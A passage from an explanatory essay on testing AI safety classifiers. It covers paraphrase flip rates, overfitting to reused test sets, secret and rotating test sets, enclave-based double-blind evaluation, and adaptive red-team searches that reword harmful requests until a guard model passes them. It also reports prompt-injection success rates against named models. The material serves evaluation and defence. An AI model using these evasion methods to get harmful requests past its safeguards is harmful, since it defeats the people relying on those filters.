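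Filter 3.3 may be steadier under every kind of rewording. Alternatively, the vendor may have trained it on the 4,800 texts, or on others in the same twelve styles, in which case it could be as unsteady as before under a thirteenth style. The vendor may also have built many versions and kept the one with the lowest measured flip rate. If twenty versions all have a true rate of 10%, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lowest measured rate averages about 8.1%.

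A vendor that sees only the scores, and none of the texts, can still choose the version of its classifier that scored best by luck. Rerunning the same transformations with new seeds would reveal the luck, but only new transformations would show whether the vendor had corrected the classifier's failures on just those twelve styles.

### Training guard models on paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos measured how well training on paraphrases carries over to other styles. They used six open guard models, a larger and a smaller version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Qwen then paraphrased its answers and judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning.

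Qwen is not an especially good judge. On 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close equivalents. That figure probably understates its reliability here, because only a quarter of those pairs were equivalent. If four in five of Qwen's own paraphrases were faithful, then at the same error rates, 96% of the ones it accepted would be faithful. Still, it accepted some doubtful pairs. In one, a sentence about people having to return to "their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and Llama Guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Many annotators would agree that the second version is nastier.

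Pinneri and Louizos calculated any-flip rates at a threshold of 0.5, separately for answers that the guard model scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or above). Before any training, ordinary paraphrases rarely flipped the confidently safe answers but flipped between 36% and 75% of the confidently unsafe ones. The six high rates probably come from few texts, since three of them are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which is typical of small counts. In contrast, one model's rate of 0.06% for confidently safe answers implies at least 1,500 texts.

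Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard model without human labels. They calculated one target score for each answer and its paraphrases, then trained the model to move all the scores in that group towards it. Using the mean as the target often gave the fewest flips, so a developer who looked only at flip rates would have chosen it. But it also pushed scores towards "safe". Some models stopped rating anything as confidently unsafe, and average accuracy on a test with human labels fell.

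Their preferred target depends on the shape of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the main group. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution. With this target the average flip rate fell by 45–81%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five models and fell by 0.1 for the sixth. (The average gives the three confidence bands equal weight, however few texts a band contains.)

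Pinneri and Louizos then tried four styles that the training had not included: Shakespearean English, legal English, melodrama and pirate talk. These are the any-flip rates before and after training:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
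| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The gains only partly carried over. Answers confidently classified as unsafe flipped less often for all six models, but those confidently classified as safe flipped more often for three, including both versions of Llama Guard. For a company using Llama Guard 3 8B, rewording would get fewer flagged answers past the classifier but cause more false alarms.

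Testing with ordinary paraphrases would have made the models look much more robust. After training, these paraphrases flipped an average of 0.08% of the larger models' confidently safe answers, while the unseen styles flipped between 4% and 27%.

The before and after figures don't cover quite the same texts, because each model's own scores decide which band a text falls into, and training changes the scores. The paper's temperature scaling experiment shows how much this can matter. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant, which pulls scores towards 0.5 without moving any across it, so it can't create or remove flips. Yet it cut the flip rate in ShieldGemma's ambiguous band from 50% to 3%. With the constant of 5 that the paper used for ShieldGemma, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71, so many stable answers presumably moved into the ambiguous band and lowered the flip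 rate there. It would have been better to sort the texts once, by the untrained model's scores, and keep the same groups throughout.

Pinneri and Louizos also acknowledge that the training and test paraphrases may share stylistic quirks, and they recommend testing on human-written paraphrases. The same concern applies to any published generator, because a vendor who has the frozen generator behind a test can produce unlimited training data in the test's style without copying any test text.

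### What happened to reused test sets

Machine learning developers have tuned their models to the same public test sets for years, usually with far less overfitting than is possible in the worst case.

In 2018 and 2019, researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another standard image collection, by repeating the original collection process. Scores fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too. If the apparent progress had come from years of reusing the old tests, the newest models should have lost the most. The lower scores seem to come mostly from slight differences between the old and new images.

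One explanation is that the models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When one model has been lucky with a test set, a similar model has probably been lucky too, so choosing between them adds little further luck. The same should hold for successive versions of one classifier. In the twenty-version example, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would raise the average lowest rate from 8.1% to 8.7%, closer to the true 10%.

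Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the usual rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, then picked the combination that scored best on a separate validation set and the one that scored best on the test set. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a paraphrase recognition task. Both methods picked the same settings in nearly half the CIFAR-10 runs.

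The paper reports that the inflation is statistically significant everywhere, but this isn't very informative, because the winner chosen on the test set can never score lower there than a winner chosen on other data. The size of the inflation and its effect on rankings are more useful. When every model was tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three tasks, and one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two.

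That reassurance holds only if everyone tunes on the test set. On the paraphrase task, a model called ALBERT came fourth with 84.3%, behind XLNet with 84.8%. If ALBERT's developers had been the only ones to tune on the test set, it would have scored 85.7% and taken third place. A comparison of two safety classifiers has the same problem if one vendor tuned its product to the frozen set and the other didn't know the set existed.

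Fregonara and colleagues also point out that random search is a weak way to exploit a test, because it doesn't learn from earlier scores. Each run covered a single search, so the results don't measure what accumulates when many groups reuse a test for years.

None of this makes it safe to train on the test texts. As a check, Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on the test data, and every one reached at least 98.9% accuracy. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 replications repeated the original collection methods, so they couldn't show how the models would perform on a different kind of image. Pinneri and Louizos came closer to testing that with unseen styles, on which the results were mixed.

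### A score for every transformation

Engineers want a flip rate for each transformation, but as Allouah and Duchi showed, detailed scores can make a reused test easier to overfit.

One precaution is to release new scores only when a version clearly improves on earlier ones. Allouah and Duchi tried this in their simulated attack on HELM Capabilities, a language-model benchmark with five tasks. They released a result only if it beat every earlier entry by more than half a percentage point under some weighting of the tasks. With this rule, the attacker's final entry came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 67% of trials, down from 93%. When the attacker saw only overall scores, a similar rule reduced the share from 56% to 8%. Larger margins helped more, but they can hide real improvements.

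The number of possible records also depends on how readers combine the scores. Suppose a test has twelve transformations, and a new record counts only if it improves on the old one by at least 5 percentage points. If readers compare versions on one transformation at a time, each flip rate can improve by that much at most twenty times, so there can be at most 240 new records. If readers can weight the transformations however they like, the number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of transformations. Readers can use any weighting if a report lists all twelve rates.

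For a withheld set, the vendor should probably get only the registered main measure and any direction-specific rate that the plan promised. The rates for individual transformations can come from a separate practice set, where overfitting does less damage. However, customers who care about a particular dialect, for example, would not get an independent figure for it. Limiting the results this way also doesn't fully protect the set. Allouah and Duchi prove that, in the worst case, announcing only which version is best under various weightings can leak as much as giving the scores.

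### What publication gives away

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should give enough information for others to understand and trust their results. For a rephrasing test, that ideally includes the texts, so readers can check the labels and recalculate the flip rate with different exclusions. FutureHouse could check the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* because it could read the questions.

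Once the texts are public, though, any developer can train on them. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), an article by a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks, notes that even companies that prohibit this struggle to keep test data out of their enormous training sets. It cites BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmark quality, in which 26 AI benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100.

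Publishing the harmful texts can also help people evade classifiers. A rephrasing that turned a flagged request into an unflagged one will keep working at least until the vendor fixes the classifier, and it may work on other companies' classifiers for longer. The testers can publish the harmless half of the set, the code and the definitions of the transformations, and give the harmful half only to researchers they have vetted.

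Testers have several ways to balance these concerns:

| Arrangement | Can the developer train on the test texts? | Who can check the texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit a hash, release the files after the run | For later versions, yes | Everyone, after the run |
| Publish a practice set, withhold the test set | Only on the practice texts | Everyone for the practice set, few people for the rest |
| Replace texts regularly | On retired texts, if they are public | Everyone for retired texts, if they are public |
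| Have an outside custodian run the test | No, if the custodian keeps them secret | People the custodian admits |

None of these arrangements stops a developer from adapting the classifier to its scores.

### Releasing the files after the run

The simplest arrangement is to deposit a hash of the set, run the test, and publish everything afterwards. Outsiders can then check whether the two texts in each pair mean the same thing. But once the set is public, the vendor can train Filter 3.3 on it, so the next test needs new texts.

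The vendor may even see them earlier. If Filter 3.2 runs on the vendor's servers, the testers have to send all 4,800 texts there, and the vendor can keep them. Testers usually rely on contracts and the vendor's promise not to log the traffic, but an outsider can't easily verify that the vendor complies.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) raises a related problem. Someone running evaluations for several organizations can claim to have tested blind, and nobody can confirm it. The paper proposes a protocol on a blockchain (a shared record that no single participant controls) to enforce the order in which participants commit to their scores and reveal them. The only evidence for the protocol so far is a pilot with a few questions. A dated deposit with a trusted registry also establishes the order and takes much less work. The blockchain mainly helps when the participants can't agree on a registry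 to trust.

### A practice set and a secret one

AILuminate, a benchmark run by MLCommons, grades chatbots on their replies to hazardous requests and keeps most of its prompts private. *AILuminate* (2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, drawn at random from the same pool. Each set has 1,000 prompts for every one of twelve hazards, such as violent crime or self-harm. Developers use the practice set to find problems, and MLCommons uses the confidential official set for grading. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting. Although AILuminate doesn't test classifiers, a rephrasing test could use the same arrangement.

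Only a tenth of the practice set is freely available, and developers can request the rest, although MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public. Developers can also take an online practice test, which uses the same private grading system as the official test. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the practice test covers about half of the full prompt set, presumably the practice half, and very closely approximates the official result. Developers can use their practice scores internally but can't publish them under MLCommons' name.

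The official results, both overall and for each hazard, are published as grades on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. These grades reveal much less about the secret prompts than exact percentages would. A single grade carries at most 2.3 bits of information about the prompts, and twelve hazard grades carry at most 28 bits.

Because chance alone decided which prompts went into which set, a developer who hasn't seen the official prompts should do about equally well on both. A much better result on the practice set suggests that the developer trained on its prompts. However, a random split can't reveal whether the developer has learned the style of the whole pool. For that, a rephrasing test has to withhold some of the transformations as well as some of the texts. Suppose the testers publish rephrasings made with six of their twelve transformations, and the vendor trains Filter 3.3 on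 those. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Texts | Filter 3.2 | Filter 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 10% | 2% |
| Withheld, made with the six published transformations | 10% | 4% |
| Withheld, made with the other six | 10% | 9% |

The rise from 2% to 4% comes from training on particular texts. The larger rise from 4% to 9% shows that most of the improvement was limited to six styles. If the testers had split the texts at random and used the same transformations in both sets, they would have seen only the first two rows and concluded that the vendor had more than halved the flip rate.

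### Replacing texts as they wear out

BenchRisk gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, far above the median, but MLCommons expects even its private prompts to lose their value over time. It is therefore building a system to replace them, with the first parts due in 2026. It will retire prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between AI systems, not on fixed dates. Whenever prompts are added or retired, the system will recalculate how well the set covers the twelve hazards and different levels of difficulty, and contributors will write new prompts to fill the gaps. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and why, and to publish its methods while keeping the prompts secret.

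This makes sense for a benchmark that must keep separating good systems from bad ones. It is a drawback when estimating a flip rate, because the replacement rule is adaptive, meaning it depends on the outputs of the systems under test. Suppose a classifier flips on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and the testers retire 400 pairs on which no classifier has flipped. The first classifier's flip rate rises from 10% to 16.7%, although neither the classifier nor the remaining texts have changed. MLCommons plans to use item response theory, the statistical method behind exams like the SAT, which can estimate each prompt's difficulty and so partly correct for such changes. A rephrasing test can avoid the problem more simply by retiring texts at random.

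### An outside custodian

If the testers give their texts to the vendor, the vendor can train on them. If the vendor gives its classifier to the testers, they could copy it. An independent body could hold both, but both sides would have to trust it.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical way round this. Google tested one of its Gemini Flash Lite models on secret prompts without seeing them, and the evaluators never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). OpenMined, one of the partners, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied the prompts from their unpublished reserves.

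The model ran on the prompts inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. The enclave produces a hash of what it is running, which each side can compare with what it agreed to. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report on the method, says that if the model tried to alter its weights or its surroundings, the hash would no longer match and the run would halt. The enclave was part of Google's own cloud service and the model was also Google's, so the evaluators still had to rely on this mechanism to protect their prompts from the company.

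The report describes running the method on the largest language models, which need many linked machines, as the next milestone. Size is unlikely to be an obstacle for safety classifiers, which are usually much smaller. The largest of the six that Pinneri and Louizos tested has nine billion parameters, while the report puts frontier models beyond a trillion.

Because an enclave keeps the texts secret, the public can't check whether the rephrasings kept their meaning. The custodian could let a few independent judges review the pairs and publish how many they rejected. The vendor will still learn the flip rate, so the custodian should limit how many versions the vendor can submit and list every submitted version in the report.

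### A new batch for each version

Testers who expect to test several versions of Filter 3 could prepare all the texts at the start. They write rephrasings for 1,200 seeds, check every pair, divide the seeds at random into three batches of 400, and deposit a separate hash for each batch. They test Filter 3.2 on the first batch and then publish the harmless half of that batch. When Filter 3.3 comes out, they open the second batch and run both versions on it.

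The testers should run the old version again because batches differ by chance. Suppose Filter 3.2 has a flip rate of 10% on the first batch and 11% on the second, while Filter 3.3 has 7% on the second. The fair estimate of the improvement is 4 points, since both versions were tested on the same texts and the vendor developed neither against them. If Filter 3.3 has only 3% on the first batch, the vendor probably fitted it to that batch to some extent. All three batches use the same twelve transformations, however, so the testers should also reserve a few transformations for the third batch.

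## Why attackers who adapt call for a different test

Someone who wants to get a harmful request past a filter tries one rewording, sees whether the filter blocks it, and adjusts the next. A tester who has to fix all the rewordings in advance can't adjust, and so is weaker than real attackers. A test with fixed rewordings can therefore make the filter look more secure than it is.

There is good evidence for this objection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of protecting AI agents from malicious instructions in the data they read. On one model, each defence's worst failure rate, averaged across defences, was 21.7% against fixed attacks and 41.8% against attacks that adapted. Some of the gap may come from the test cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable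 subset" of 40. But its direction is consistent with earlier results, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note that attackers who adapt have repeatedly broken defences that had held up against fixed attacks.

Ruth's flip rate isn't a claim about attackers, though. How far a tester may adapt depends on which of these claims the test is meant to support:

- Ordinary rewording changes the filter's verdict in 10% of cases.
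- No rewording gets a harmful request past the filter.
- An attacker with 20 attempts per request succeeds in 12% of cases.

The claim about ordinary rewording still needs a non-adaptive test, because most customers aren't studying the filter's verdicts.

### One counterexample is enough

A single harmful rewording that the filter passes refutes the claim that no rewording gets through. How Omar found it doesn't matter. He can follow hunches, discard a thousand failures and ask colleagues for hints, because he isn't calculating a success rate that these choices could distort. He only has to show that the text is harmful and that others get the same verdict from the filter. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls this use of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) an "existence proof", and the paper's conditions for comparing success rates don't apply here.

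A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the universal claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting an upper limit instead. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 520 trials this is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of a browser test. By the same formula, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, so "may have solved" is a good deal stronger than the result supports. Even the 2.3% figure assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the ones attackers would try.

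The formula also requires independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last, has run only one trial. With *n* = 1, the upper limit is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

A failed campaign can be good evidence that a filter is strong if the campaign usually breaks weak filters and rarely breaks strong ones. Suppose it breaks 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones. It fails against 10% of weak filters and 90% of strong ones, so a failure divides the odds that this filter is weak by nine. If it instead breaks 85% of strong filters, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. Testers can measure the rate for weak filters by running the same campaign on a filter they know is weak, though Kaur says that laboratories almost never report this. The rate for strong filters is harder to establish.

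### Freezing the search instead of the texts

The claim about an attacker with 20 attempts is also about a rate, but each trial is a whole search. This rate is the share of flagged requests for which a particular search procedure finds an unflagged version within a particular budget. The rephrased texts may depend on the filter's verdicts, because the attacker being measured uses those verdicts to guide the search. The tester therefore fixes the procedure, its budget, its stopping rule and its success criterion in advance, rather than the texts.

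Drug trials have a similar arrangement. The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* describes guidance for trials in which researchers make preplanned changes after an interim look at the data.

Suppose Omar automates his method with a program that writes a rewording, receives the filter's verdict and writes another. He takes 200 harmful requests that the filter flags in their original form. The program starts afresh on each request, using nothing it learned from the others, so that the 200 searches are separate trials. Omar also has to decide whether the program sees the filter's score or only its verdict, because an attacker can use the score to see when he is getting closer to a rewording that passes.

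#### Budget

Success rates mean little without the number of attempts. On one test of resistance to planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. (With safeguards, the second figure was 57.1%.)

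A tester can't calculate the success rate for a large budget of attempts from the rate for one attempt, and has to run the full budget instead. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attackers' success rate would have passed 95% by the sixteenth attempt. It was still well short of that after 200, presumably because some cases are much harder than others. If Omar records the attempt on which each request first got through, one run with 20 attempts also gives him the rate for every smaller budget.

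The effort put into an attack can change which system looks best. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested 42 image encoders, programs that turn pictures into numbers for other software to use. Seventeen lost at least 20 percentage points under a more thorough attack. Choosing 11 encoders for closer testing by their survival rates under a brief attack caught only five of those 17. Choosing 11 at random would catch between four and five on average.

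An attacker's success depends on the search method as well as the number of attempts. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the same guard model let through 3% of attacks from one search procedure and 19% from another, even though the second had one-thirtieth of the budget. Apart from sampling error, Omar's 12% is therefore a lower bound on the success rate of the best attacker with 20 attempts, who would do at least as well as Omar's program.

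Searches also vary from run to run. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated one search against an undefended model, the sets of requests that succeeded had an average correlation of only 0.62. Omar should register several complete runs and report how much they differ.

#### Stopping and success

The program stops working on a request after its first success or its twentieth attempt. Stopping at the first flip can bias the flip rate per attempt, as an earlier example showed, but it does no harm here because further attempts can't undo a success. Omar also commits to running all 200 requests, regardless of the early results.

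The success criterion needs more care than in a fixed test. An adaptive search continues until the filter passes something, so it will also find the judge's mistakes. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a harmless request that the filter rightly passes but the judge still counts as harmful. Over 20 attempts, 33% of requests would produce a false success, even if the filter never made an error.

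A second judge can review every winning text, since each request has at most one at a time. If that judge rejects a text, the program should resume with its remaining attempts. Otherwise the request would count as a failure even though some attempts were never used.

The criterion must also cover responses that the judge declines to grade. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the language model used as the judge declined to grade 28 of the undefended model's 300 responses. The attack success rate is 66% if those 28 count as failures and 75% if they count as successes. Choosing between these after seeing both figures could shift the result by nine percentage points without any change to the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a second model grade the 28 responses.

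### If the procedure changes as well

Suppose Omar's program gets 24 of the 200 requests past the filter, or 12%. He notices that most of the 24 share a style, tells the program to start with that style, and runs the same requests again. This time 60 get through. He reports that an attacker with 20 attempts succeeds in 30% of cases.

The first run sent the filter more than 3,500 texts, and Omar used what he learned from them to write the program's new instructions. An attacker with 20 attempts and no experience of this filter doesn't have that knowledge. Omar also tuned the instructions on the same 200 requests he used to measure the improvement, so some of the 30% may be luck.

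He can repair the claim by freezing the revised program, running it on 200 new requests, and listing the earlier texts as part of the attacker's preparation. The new figure would then describe an attacker who has studied the filter at length, while the 12% figure describes one who hasn't. Both figures are useful, as long as nobody presents the new one as the result for an unprepared attacker.

A vendor could also lower the result by cutting the budget to five attempts after seeing 12%, on the grounds that it suspends accounts after five flagged messages. That may be an excellent reason for the limit, but it applied equally before the run, when the vendor could have set the limit without knowing the result. Similarly, a tester who tries five programs and publishes only the most successful leaves out four-fifths of the search. If a real attacker could try all five, the registered procedure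 should run all five in turn, with 100 attempts per request.

Testers can improve a procedure without tuning it to the system under test by developing it on other systems. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) did this for defences of image classifiers. It assembled combinations of attacks with budgets of up to 12,000 queries, checked them on 13 defences it had not used to choose the combinations, and only then used them to evaluate all 30 defences. The attacks came almost as close to the best known results on the 13 as on the defences used for development.

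| Claim | Suitable test | What to freeze | What a pass allows the tester to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording changes the verdict in at most x% of cases | Non-adaptive test on a sample of ordinary rewordings | Seeds, rewordings, threshold and scoring rules | The flip rate for this kind of wording is probably no higher than x% |
| No rewording gets through | Any search, adaptive or not | The filter's version and the definition of a counterexample | This search found no counterexample |
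| An attacker with this budget succeeds in at most y% of cases | Repeated runs of one adaptive search | Procedure, budget, stopping rule and success criterion | This procedure probably succeeds no more often than y%; a better one might |

### A fault that a stronger attack doesn't reveal

All three tests assume that the classifier received the text under test. If it didn't, a cleverer attacker won't help. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study of guard models placed in front of other models, shows how badly test results can mislead when this assumption fails.

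When such a system refuses a request, either the guard blocked it or the model behind the guard declined to answer. Published results usually give only the total. Zhang and colleagues separated the two at no extra cost, because a block replaces the model's reply with a fixed message that a program can count exactly. They ran WildGuard, one of the classifiers in Punjabi's audit, in front of two models, with 100 requests in each condition, and varied what the guard received:

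| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder without the request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The message as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the message | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A deployed guard can face either of the first two conditions. The third can't occur in use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't send the plain version too. A test program can create that condition by accident because it holds both versions. Under the third condition, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 25–48% when the guard received the real message.

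A stronger attack usually fixes an overoptimistic security test, but it would not help here, because the guard would receive the plain request however long the attacker adapted. The attacker's failures would then look like proof that the guard withstands adaptive attack. The equivalent mistake in a rephrasing test is to send the classifier the seed instead of the rewording. The flip rate will then be 0% under any transformation and any budget, unless the classifier's output is random.

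The placeholder would also produce a flip rate of 0%. Zhang and colleagues gave two text-only guards 300 inputs of this kind, 100 harmful and 200 harmless, and neither guard blocked any. A tester can detect both faults by saving the exact text that reached the classifier. Adding a few texts that the classifier should flag and a few that it shouldn't would expose the placeholder, but not the substituted seed.

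It is not known how often published results have this fault. Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark stores the plain request and the attacker's message side by side without marking which is which, but they found no published figure inflated by the confusion. The effect can be large, however. In their own results for another defence, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3, which was no longer significant, once the defence received only what an attacker would send.

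The researchers decided to calculate the guard's share after seeing the first results, so they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations. Both held. The share divides refusals between the guard and the model. It doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevents, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. When the message was left as sent, adding WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points, and the drop was significant in three of four comparisons.

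For a company buying a guard, the split between refusals by the guard and refusals by the model behind it matters most when the company changes that model. In one comparison, a system whose guard could read the whole input refused 100 of 100 requests, and the guard blocked 99 of them. A system whose guard received only the placeholder refused 91, and the guard blocked none. With a model that answered most such requests, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 2% with the guard that could read everything, and 59% and 61% with two guards that received the placeholder.
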